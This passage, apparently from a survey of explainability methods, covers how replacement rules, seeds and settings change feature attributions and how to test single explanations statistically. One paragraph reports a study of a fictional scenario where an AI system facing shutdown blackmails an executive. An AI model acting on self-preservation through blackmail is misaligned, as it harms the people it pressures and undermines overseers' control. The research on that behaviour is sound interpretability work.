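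The correlation does not have to be perfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a version in which the two features only sometimes agree. If they agree for 90% of applicants, the conditional values are 0.30 for the job and 0.20 for the salary. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of Shapley value are equal only when the features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional values because the inputs to a program cause its output, and changing the salary entry would not change the output. But computing these values requires the model's output for people with a job and no salary, who do not appear in the data. This is harmless when the model is a known formula, whereas no training example has corrected a trained network's output for such people.

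Conditional values avoid impossible applicants, but like the log of past labels, they cannot show an auditor which entry the software uses. A second model that used only the salary entry would agree with the first on every real applicant, and its conditional values would also be 0.25 and 0.25. Covert and colleagues still prefer the conditional rule because, they argue, it is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both rules, since the conditional rule also requires a separate model of how the features relate to one another.

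In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants change their highest-scoring features to average values. Applicants who followed the interventional scores lowered their predicted risk much faster than those who followed the conditional scores. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model like this one, a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. Still, a refused applicant would want to know how much each change would lower their predicted risk.

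A biologist uses the model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional values, averaged over many samples, ranked more of those 40 genes near the top. Conditional values also assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it, because it correlates with features such as waist size. That would be an error when describing which inputs the model uses, but it could help someone who suspects that a lender's model uses a proxy for a forbidden characteristic.

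The term "SHAP value" can refer to more than one quantity. According to Janzing and colleagues, SHAP's creators defined it with conditional averages, then approximated those with interventional averages, which are easier to compute.

### When the edited input is strange

Most of these rules produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on accidents such as the training seed, which sets the random numbers used in the training run. They find the usual objection, that a changed output may show only that the input is strange, too weak. For one trained model, the edit clearly caused the change in output,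 because the analyst changed nothing else.

One example is BERT, a language model, trained to rate the sentiment of single words. The analyst explains each rating by replacing the word with a special mask token and comparing the two ratings. Every word is therefore compared with the model's rating of the mask, but nothing in the sentiment data taught the model what that rating should be. Suppose that two training runs both rate "decent" at 0.60, but one rates the mask at 0.50 and the other at 0.80. "Decent" then has an effect of +0.10 in one model and −0.20 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about the word. Both effects are exact, but neither shows what the training data taught the model about "decent".

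Hase and colleagues compared replacement rules by removing the same random words from texts under each rule and recording how much accuracy fell. It fell least with mask tokens and with a method that hides words from the rest of the network. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10 points worse than masking. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though it produces the most natural text. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the altered text is, because a fluent substitute that changes a review's meaning will also lower accuracy.

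Their remedy is to train the models on edited inputs as well. For each training text, they added a copy with 50 to 95% of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, accuracy on edited texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between rules almost vanished. Explanations also looked worse. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that a random search had identified as important lowered the standard models' confidence by 56 points on average, but the retrained models' by only 32. Some of the 56-point drop was probably a reaction to broken text.

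Hase and colleagues acknowledge that retraining cannot guarantee the removal of the seed's influence. Retraining also produces a different model, which does little to help an auditor explain a decision the old model has already made. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues examine another scheme, which removes the supposedly important features from the data and trains again. Hase and colleagues point out that the best-known version can assess only large sets of explanations at once, so it cannot support a conclusion about one output. The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and choose more natural replacements. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* does this for numerical data by restricting the calculation to the region where real inputs lie.

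### The ICE experiments

*ICE* takes the same approach with text, and measures how much the choice of rule changes the result. It keeps only the words that an explanation picked out, applies a rule to all the others, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept words})-s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty})}$$

Here *s* is the model's score for its original answer. In the worked example, the model gives the full film review a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. The explanation names "gorgeous" and "seductive", and deleting everything else gives a score of 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The second rule, retrieval infill, replaces the other words with words from other examples, excluding any that indicate a label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so retention drops to 0.39.

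A retention of 0.79 means little if any two words would score as high. *ICE* therefore repeats the calculation with 50 random word sets of the same size and reports the win rate, which is the share of those sets that the explanation beats. The same comparison can also yield a p-value. For this sentence, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. *ICE* describes this as a change from "faithful" to "weakly faithful", but it defines any win rate above 60% as faithful, so both results should count as "faithful".

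The main results are averages, not verdicts on sentences. *ICE* covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, with 500 examples from each. It tests two kinds of explanation, gradients and attention scores, which measure how heavily the model's attention heads weight each word. Some average win rates for attention are:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
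|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 (short film reviews) | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB (long film reviews) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The first row shows the most extreme case, where attention appears to explain Llama-3.2's answers very well with deletion but does worse than random words with infill. Gradient explanations for the same model and task scored about 84% with deletion and 83% with infill, so which kind of explanation looks better also depends on the replacement rule.

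On long reviews, infill instead gives the higher win rate for four of the seven models. *ICE* suggests that deleting most of a long review badly damages the text, while infill preserves its length.

Such large gaps are unusual. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap is 1.7 points in favour of deletion. Ignoring direction, the median is 2.4 points and the mean is 4.6, which falls to 2.7 without Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI. For comparison, the confidence interval for that model's 86.4% extends about four points either way. Changing the rule moved 5 of the 28 attention results across 55%, the threshold above which *ICE* counts a result as positive evidence. The rule usually has little effect on an average, but an analyst cannot tell in advance when the effect will be large.

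### When two rules agree

*ICE* recommends reporting results under at least two replacement rules, and treating agreement between them as strong evidence and disagreement as uncertainty. It tests this on four of the cases in which gradients picked out words such as "a", and both rules gave win rates of 0%. In two settings that *ICE* describes as genuinely faithful, both rules gave average win rates above 77%, less than eight points apart.

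This is weak support, because neither group has an independent answer to check against. People expect the adjectives to matter, but *ICE* found almost no correlation between its win rates and the words people mark as important. *ICE*'s own win rates were already among the highest in the two faithful settings.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how agreement between replacement methods can mislead. On 100 short reviews, attention explanations of GPT-2 had an average win rate of 59.8% with deletion, but 12.9% and 13.4% with two kinds of mask token. An analyst who used only the two masks would have seen nearly identical estimates, both far worse than chance. *ICE*'s explanation is that the masks make models of this type produce degenerate output. The mask results also cast doubt on *ICE*'s suggestion that analysts treat two conflicting estimates as bounds, because the mask win rates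 are far below both the deletion and infill win rates for GPT-2 on this dataset.

Deletion and infill could also share a flaw, because both leave a few of the original words in text that nobody would write. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text can cause a model to refuse to answer, and that a model may rely more on stored knowledge than on the input. Comparing with random word sets cancels damage that affects all sets equally, but not damage that favours some words over others.

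Suppose a model reads "A man plays guitar on stage" and "The man is sleeping", and correctly answers that the sentences contradict each other. It does this by comparing the intact sentences, but it also answers "contradiction" to any fragment containing "sleeping". An explanation that names only "sleeping" would then beat nearly every random set under both rules, so both rules would support a wrong explanation of how the model handled the intact pair.

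Nor does agreement between averages, such as Qwen's 77.3% and 77.5%, show that the two rules agree about any single pair of sentences.

A second rule is most useful if it fails in different ways from the first. In the guitar player example, an analyst could keep the text natural by rewriting the first sentence as "A man naps on a sofa" and leaving the second unchanged, much as CEBaB does with restaurant reviews. If the model stops answering "contradiction", the word "sleeping" was not enough to produce that answer in an intact pair, whatever the win rates were.

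## Measuring how much a result changes with seeds and settings

A replacement rule defines what an analyst is trying to measure, but the measurement can still vary from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application a model rejects with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the main factors are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In a second run, with the same model and application, they are her savings, checking account and credit history.

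The two runs differed only in the explainer seed, which sets the explanation method's random choices. A new explainer seed gives another estimate of the same quantity, so the differences between runs shrink as the analyst takes more samples. The generation seed determines which words a language model draws when it writes an answer. Changing it gives another answer from the same model, and the answers keep varying no matter how many the analyst collects. Changing the training seed produces a different model, which may work differently.

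### Sampling error in an attribution

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, as LIME does. The main difference, according to *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), is how the two methods weight the copies. KernelSHAP's weights make the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A different random sample of copies gives slightly different coefficients.

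Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, explained each input ten times and measured the average distance between the ten sets of scores. For LIME on a breast cancer dataset, the distance was 0.051 with 25 samples and 0.024 with 100, close to the expected halving.

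The rule fails with very few samples. For KernelSHAP on the same dataset, the distance was about 83,000 with 25 samples and 0.45 with 50. The dataset has 30 features, and 25 samples are too few to determine 30 coefficients. Captum, the software library Müller and colleagues used, had a default of 25 samples for KernelSHAP.

Slack and colleagues developed versions of both methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that attach an interval to each score. They tested the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 altered copies and checking whether they contained the score from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals did so in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset, and BayesSHAP's in 88% to 98%. They also derived a formula for the total number of copies *n* needed for a margin of *W* on either side of a score:

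$$n\approx\frac{4\,s^2z^2}{\bar{\pi}\,W^2}$$

Here *s*² is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight of a copy, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If *s*² is 0.01 and π̄ is 0.5, a margin of 0.05 requires about 120 copies and a margin of 0.025 requires about 490. An analyst can estimate *s*² from a small first batch and then calculate how many more to run. This is better than running the same number of copies for every input, because the number needed varies. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest margin Slack and colleagues tried, and up to 20,000 at tighter ones.

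A narrow interval shows only that the analyst has found the best linear fit. That fit may still describe the model badly, and taking more samples does not change this. In an experiment on census data described below, LIME's fits typically accounted for only about 55% of the weighted variation in the model's outputs.

SHAP has another source of noise, because it fills in absent features with values from a background set of real examples. Hwang and colleagues explained every prediction five times, drawing 100 background rows at random for each run. For a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. The dataset has only ten features, so their limit of 1,024 feature combinations was enough to cover every possible one. The disagreement should therefore come almost entirely from the background rows, and using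 more rows reduces it.

Alice's data came from German Credit, a smaller dataset where such cases seem to be rarer. The feature with the highest average score ranked first in about 96 to 97% of runs on that dataset.

The scores changed little in all these experiments, but even a small change can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied features. The claim that income contributed about 0.10 may therefore be stable even when the claim that it mattered most is not.

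### Comparing a change with the noise

If an analyst changes how age is recorded and the attribution for age changes, the difference means little unless it is larger than a rerun alone would produce. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured both kinds of change for a random forest, a set of decision trees whose outputs are averaged. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket, left the model unchanged, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people before and after.

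To measure the noise, Patel also explained the original data repeatedly with different seeds. The typical movement of the age score between two such runs, called the noise floor, was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table gives the movement caused by the brackets as a multiple of that floor:

| Age brackets | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
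| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's scores moved by more than the floor in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two. The brackets still had some effect on LIME in the other four. Patel used the same seed before and after the change, which cancels much of the noise, whereas the floor was measured between runs with different seeds. In those four conditions, someone who compared one ordinary LIME run from before the change with one from after it could not have told the effect from noise.

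Patel shows that putting ages into brackets is, for KernelSHAP, exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with a different age, compared with background people whose ages have also changed. The scores should move if the model treats those ages differently, so KernelSHAP's larger response does not make it less reliable. After bracketing, the three highest-ranked features typically stayed the same under both methods.

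Patel had three KernelSHAP runs per person in each condition, or 360 in total. Runs for the same person resemble one another, so treating all 360 as independent would make the results look too precise. Patel therefore calculated confidence intervals by drawing 120 people at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed in each draw, and keeping all of each person's runs together. More runs per person give a better estimate of that person's score, but finding out how far the pattern extends requires more people. For a verdict about one person, the relevant noise floor is that person's own, which the analyst can measure by rerunning the explanation of that case.

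### When the model's answer is random

The previous example of a hint that raises the rate of answer A from 40% to 70% assumed that those rates were known. In practice an analyst estimates them from a limited number of runs. With *n* runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$(p_1-p_0)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With 20 runs per condition, this gives 0.30 ± 0.29, so the hint's effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 60 percentage points. If the analyst repeated the experiment, the new interval would include zero about half the time. With about 40 runs per condition, that risk falls to one in five. With 100 runs per condition, the margin is 0.13, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 700.

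The estimated range for the probability that the hint was necessary in the logged run, 0.43 to 0.86, is also subject to sampling error. If each rate is estimated from 100 runs, the lower end could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.56.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, apply repeated sampling to single sentences in a chain of thought. They keep the text before a sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and select the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the final answers of these continuations with those that follow the original sentence. The result is still a rate, but it is more specific than a rate for the whole prompt because it describes how this piece of reasoning tends to continue.

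Models often restate an idea after it has been removed. The researchers therefore resample each time the idea returns, and count the interventions needed before it stops returning. They studied a fictional scenario in which an AI system about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, taking roughly one to four interventions, and eliminating them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect.

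The self-preservation result holds for a type of sentence, not for each sentence of that type. Macar and colleagues measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities, and obtained values of about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, a value of 0.003 would correspond to a shift from 50% to about 54%. With 100 runs on each side, the margin of error for one such comparison is about 14 percentage points, so an auditor would need thousands of runs to show that one particular sentence had so small an effect.

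They also ran each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions in which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of that size, so some of the measured increases are probably too large. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers took reasoning that was written with a hint but never mentioned it, copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers. They then repeated this with progressively more sentences. The suggested answer usually became more common gradually, without a sudden jump at any one sentence. In such cases, attributing the answer to a single step would be wrong even with unlimited runs.

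The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of a 50-sentence chain of thought takes 5,000 runs. In a study of how a model judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues instead generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. This design is good for measuring the average effect of a kind of sentence, but it cannot justify a claim about any single chain.

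### When retraining changes the explanation

Müller and colleagues trained up to 100 small neural networks on each of several datasets, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The networks were about equally accurate and gave nearly identical outputs, but in most comparisons their explanations varied widely. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that, in one case, image models trained with three different seeds had three different patterns of explanation, which it calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

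How much explanations vary between training seeds may depend on how much there is to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and its newer version, ModernBERT, ten times each on 20-token sequences with random labels. Nothing in a sequence could predict its label, so no position should have scored higher than another. They recorded where each explanation method placed its top score. Between seeds, these patterns differed by an average of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, on a scale from 0 to 1. A randomization test showed that random explanations would differ less. When the models learned to recognise statements about causes, which they did almost perfectly, the differences were only 0.03 to 0.15. Part of the drop comes from a coarser measure, which used three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions.

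Choices that are not usually thought of as random can have the same effect as a seed. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models were trained on 100 different splits of the patients and with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 ranked among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation.

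Researchers often try a range of regularisation strengths, average the explanations, and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated this and found that the choice of range largely determined which model the reported list resembled. The gene HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range. In 43 of the 50, the list mixed genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the models being averaged, so the averaged explanation was not true of any one model. Bensmail also retrained a model from a published study on 20 resamples of the study's patients, and none of the 50 genes in the averaged list was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

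A claim about one deployed model can still be true when results vary across training runs. A hospital's model may rely on the gene HMGCS2 even if another run would have produced a model that ignores it. A lender owes a refused applicant an explanation of the model that made the decision, not of models it might have trained. But the lender needs to compute new explanations after every model update, even if accuracy stays the same.

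Changes in a result after retraining do count against claims about the world. If a biologist infers from one model that HMGCS2 is important for recognising tumours, equally accurate models that don't use it are evidence against that inference. Such changes also count against claims about what a model learned from its data, as in the earlier example of the word "decent", whose effect reversed between two training runs.

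Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer seed separately. The training seed generally caused more disagreement between explanations on small datasets, and the explainer seed caused more on large ones. An auditor who sees explanations change after an update should therefore rerun the explainer on the old model before concluding that the new model works differently.

### Settings of the explanation method

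Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, made an early systematic study of explainer settings for image classifiers. One method they tested slides a grey or black square across an image and records how much the classifier's confidence falls at each position. For a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares up to 29 pixels wide produced a blank map, because the classifier still recognised a ball with a small piece missing. Larger squares revealed the ball. The blank map correctly shows that hiding any one small piece had little effect, but a reader could take it to mean that the ball did not matter.

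Bansal and colleagues also compared the effect of LIME's seed with that of the number of regions into which LIME divides an image. Changing the number of regions caused 130 times as much variation in one measure of accuracy as changing the seed. This ratio is misleading for a single image because they averaged the accuracy over 1,735 images before measuring the variation. If the noise from the seed is independent from image to image, averaging shrinks it by a factor of about 42 but doesn't shrink any consistent effect of the number of regions. For one image, the number of regions might matter only about three times as much as the seed.

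Later studies found influential settings that users may not know they have chosen. By default, LIME's software for tabular data sorts every numerical feature into four ranges, so its score for age reflects being in a particular age range, not being a year older. Patel had to turn this off because LIME would otherwise have grouped ages even in the data meant to be left unchanged. With the default on, the linear models fit slightly better, but they described the person by ranges instead of exact values.

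A setting can also make results look more reliable than they are. Hwang and colleagues tested K-Means, which replaces the background rows with a few dozen or hundred typical profiles. Reruns then agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed substantially from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% when the background rows were drawn at random. The profiles define a different estimand, so more reruns would not remove the discrepancy.

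### What to repeat and how to report a flip

Before repeating anything, the analyst should write down the model version, the input, the replacement rule and the exact verdict under test. What to do next depends on the source of the variation:

| What varies | What to repeat | What to report if the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer seed | Ten runs, with new samples and new background rows | The average score and its margin, or "undecided" |
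| Generation seed | 100 runs with the edit and 100 without | Both rates and the interval for their difference |
| Explainer setting | The ten runs again for each reasonable value | The verdict under each value |
| Training seed, for a claim about the data | At least 20 retrained models | The share of models for which the verdict holds |

These numbers are starting points. The analyst should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as an interval excludes zero makes false findings more likely. Repeated runs for a single case usually take little computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours to explain 9,000 predictions, or about ten seconds each, so ten runs for one applicant would take less than two minutes.

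Ten runs that all lead to the same conclusion are weaker evidence than they seem, because this would happen about 6% of the time even if a quarter of all runs led to the opposite conclusion. The scores contain more information than a count of conclusions, so the analyst should average them and calculate a margin of error for the difference that matters.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of runs instead of one. This is useful, but the share of runs that support a conclusion is easy to misread. In the film review, "gorgeous" outranks "witty" in about two-thirds of runs that use ten random orders of the adjectives, but in about 98% of runs that use 180. The model is the same in both cases, so the share depends on how many orders the analyst uses per run. By contrast, if a language model gives answer A in two-thirds of its runs, doing more runs won't change that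 share.

Ten runs of ten orders each, 100 orders in total, would put the gap between "gorgeous" and "witty" at about 0.04 ± 0.05, so the analyst should report that the two words are too close to rank. With 400 orders the margin would be about 0.026, and the analyst could say that "gorgeous" has the higher Shapley value.

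## Testing one explanation against chance

Enough reruns can show that "gorgeous" has a higher Shapley value than "witty", but not that either word did more than an arbitrary word would in its place. A hypothesis test makes that comparison. It starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that nothing unusual is going on, and produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

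Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, designed such tests for single predictions. A common null hypothesis for whole datasets is that a feature carries no information about the outcome once the other features are known. This does not work for a neural network's own output, which changes at least slightly whenever a feature changes, so the null hypothesis would always be false. Burns and colleagues instead compare the actual feature with replacements:

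$$H_0:\; f(x)\preceq f(\tilde x_S,\,x_{-S}),\qquad \tilde x_S\sim Q(\,\cdot\mid x_{-S})$$

Here *f* is the model's output, *x* is the input, *S* is the set of features under test, and *x*₋ₛ is the rest of the input. *Q* is the counterfactual distribution, which supplies uninformative replacements that fit the rest of the input. The symbol ⪯ means that the output on the left tends to be no higher than the output on the right. In this framework, a feature is important if the null hypothesis is false.

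### The randomization p-value

In the Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT), the analyst runs the model on the original input, replaces the word *M* times with draws from *Q*, and runs the model on each altered input. If *b* of the altered inputs score at least as high as the original, then

$$p=\frac{1+b}{M+1}$$

The formula treats the original word as one more draw. If the word were another draw from *Q*, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%.

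Suppose an analyst replaces "gorgeous" 50 times. When the replacements are drawn from all reviews, one altered review scores 0.97 or more, so the p-value is 2/51, or 0.039. When they are drawn from words that fit "witty" and "seductive", 15 altered reviews score 0.97 or more, and the p-value is 0.31. The two results are compatible because each replacement rule defines its own null hypothesis. Deleting the word produces only one altered review, which is too few for a useful p-value. *ICE* draws random word sets instead of random replacements. In its example, a win rate of 92% over 50 sets corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10.

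The review and the model are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the analyst's replacements. The p-value estimates the share of replacements that do at least as well as the actual word. The 5% error rate applies across many cases in which the actual word was an ordinary draw from *Q*. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that "gorgeous" mattered.

The p-value can also be high when the model uses the word. In one of Burns and colleagues' simulations, a network adds up the sizes of its 25 inputs, so it uses all of them. But a feature counts as important only if its value came from an unusual distribution, because an ordinary value produces an ordinary output. Similarly, "gorgeous" can influence the model even if replacing it with "charming" would produce a similar output.

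### Twenty words at once

An analyst who tests all 20 words of a review at the 5% level should expect one false finding even if no word matters. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports more than 30 tests. Two had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Burns and colleagues control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings, with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank *i* a limit of *i*/*m* times the target rate. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and declares that word and all the words ranked above it. With 20 words and a target of 10%, the limits rise in steps of 0.005. In this made-up example with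 199 replacements per word, the other 15 p-values are all above 0.10:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

The last p-value within its limit is at rank 4, so the analyst declares the first four words significant. This includes the second word, even though its p-value is over its limit.

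The number of replacements limits how few words the analyst can declare. With *M* = 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or 0.0196, which is above the first three limits. The analyst can therefore declare either no words or at least four, so a review that depends on a single word will appear to depend on none. To declare just one word, the analyst needs 1/(*M* + 1) to be at most 0.005, so *M* must be at least 199.

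Benjamini-Hochberg works if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way. Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter version, allows any dependence, but it requires at least 719 replacements per word to declare just one of 20 words significant.

A low false discovery rate describes the list as a whole. It doesn't mean each word has a 90% chance of being a true finding, since some may be near-certain and others doubtful. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tests 24,576 internal features of GPT-2 and interprets every significant one individually, so it uses the stricter Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding. The same reasoning applies to a verdict on one word. For 20 words at the 5% level, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0025, which requires at least 399 replacements.

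*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) reduces the number of draws by letting the analyst stop early. Its tests concern concepts in an image, such as stripes. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at every draw. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check after every draw and stop when the gambler reaches 20, whereas checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly would produce too many false findings. If every win increased the gambler's wealth by a quarter, 14 wins in a row would be enough to reach 20.

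With 20 concepts and a false discovery rate of 10%, the first concept needs a wealth of 200 and the second needs 100. This correction is valid under any dependence between the tests. Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly they reach the threshold, but they have no proven guarantees on how long a test takes.

### One replacement per word

Repeated replacement is expensive if a large model has to generate every draw. Burns and colleagues therefore developed the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), which uses one replacement per feature. The analyst subtracts the output after each replacement from the original output. If a feature is unimportant, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The analyst picks the lowest threshold *z*\* that satisfies

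$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{differences}\le -z^*\}}{\#\{\text{differences}\ge z^*\}}\le\alpha$$

where α is the target false discovery rate, and declares every feature whose difference is at least *z*\*. Suppose that 12 differences are at least 0.05 and one is −0.05 or lower. The ratio is 2/12, or 0.17, which is low enough for a target of 20%. Even without any negative differences, the analyst needs at least five findings at a target of 20% and ten at 10%, so the OSFT can never single out one word in one review.

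Burns and colleagues first tried both tests on simulated inputs for which they knew the important features. Besides the network that adds up its inputs, they used a threshold model with 100 features, which responds only when both features in a pair exceed a cut-off. The target false discovery rate was 20%, and the IRT used 100 replacements per feature. For tests of whether a feature raises the output, the results were:

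| Model and features | IRT: false discoveries | IRT: important features found | OSFT: false discoveries | OSFT: important features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, independent | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Network, independent | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Threshold, correlated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Network, correlated | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |

The false discovery rate was below the 20% target in seven of the eight results, often by a large margin, and slightly above it in the other. But both tests found almost nothing in the threshold model when its features were correlated. Coarse p-values probably explain much of the IRT's 39.3%. With 100 replacements, the analyst has to declare either at least 5 of every 100 features important or none, and only about 8 in 100 were important in that setting. Burns and colleagues compared their tests with LIME, SHAP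 and four other methods. At the same false discovery rate, their tests found more of the important features in most settings and about as many as the best alternatives in the others.

They then applied the OSFT to real models. In 50 photographs, they used an image generator to replace 222 hand-picked patches with plausible background, and the test identified 72 of the patches as important. In a picture of two impala, it selected only the animal on the right, while LIME selected only the one on the left. Replacing the animal on the right sharply reduced the probability of "impala", while replacing the other barely changed it. In 1,000 film reviews, the test identified about 4% of 95,518 word pieces as important at a target of 15%, including words such as "terrible" and "disappointed".

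These results are weaker evidence about single reviews than they appear. Four per cent is about four word pieces per review, fewer than the minimum of seven findings the OSFT needs at a target of 15%. The test worked only because Burns and colleagues applied one threshold to all the reviews together. Whether a word counts as a finding therefore depends on which other reviews are in the batch, and the false findings could be concentrated in a few reviews.

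The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker in this setting, where features of the same input may depend on one another. The proven limit on the false discovery rate is the target rate multiplied by the largest number of features tested in any input. With five patches in an image and a target of 20%, the limit is 100%. The simulations are therefore the main evidence that the OSFT controls false discoveries on real data. Moving automatically chosen patches by a single pixel changed some test results, and the lists of important patches had an average Jaccard index of 0.75.

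### Shapley values and significance

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) shows when a large Shapley value is statistically significant. Each term in the Shapley formula measures the effect of adding a feature to a set of other features. The paper turns each term into a test by fixing that set at its actual values, drawing everything else at random, and checking whether also fixing the feature under test raises the output. The IRT is the special case in which all the other features are fixed.

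If adding the feature raises the average output by γ, the expected p-value of this test is at most about 1 − γ, provided outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the test uses many draws. This bound is correct but rarely useful, because it guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only if γ is above 0.95. The largest contribution of "gorgeous" in the film review is 0.40, which gives a bound of 0.60. For a whole Shapley value φ, Teneggi and colleagues derive a combined test whose expected p-value is at most about 2(1 − φ). Lowering that bound to 0.05 requires a Shapley value of at least 0.975, but all three adjectives together account for only 0.47.

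They illustrate the problem with a network that detects infected cells in blood smears. They divided each image into quadrants, which gives eight tests per quadrant. When one quadrant contained the only infected cell, its Shapley value was close to 1 and all eight tests were significant. When two quadrants each contained infected cells, both had Shapley values of about 0.5. For each of these quadrants, only the four tests in which the other infected quadrant was absent were significant. But the bound for a Shapley value of 0.5 is 1, so the effect could not be established from the value alone, even though the tests detected it easily. An analyst who wants to claim significance should therefore run the tests.

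### Rules that hold with a stated probability

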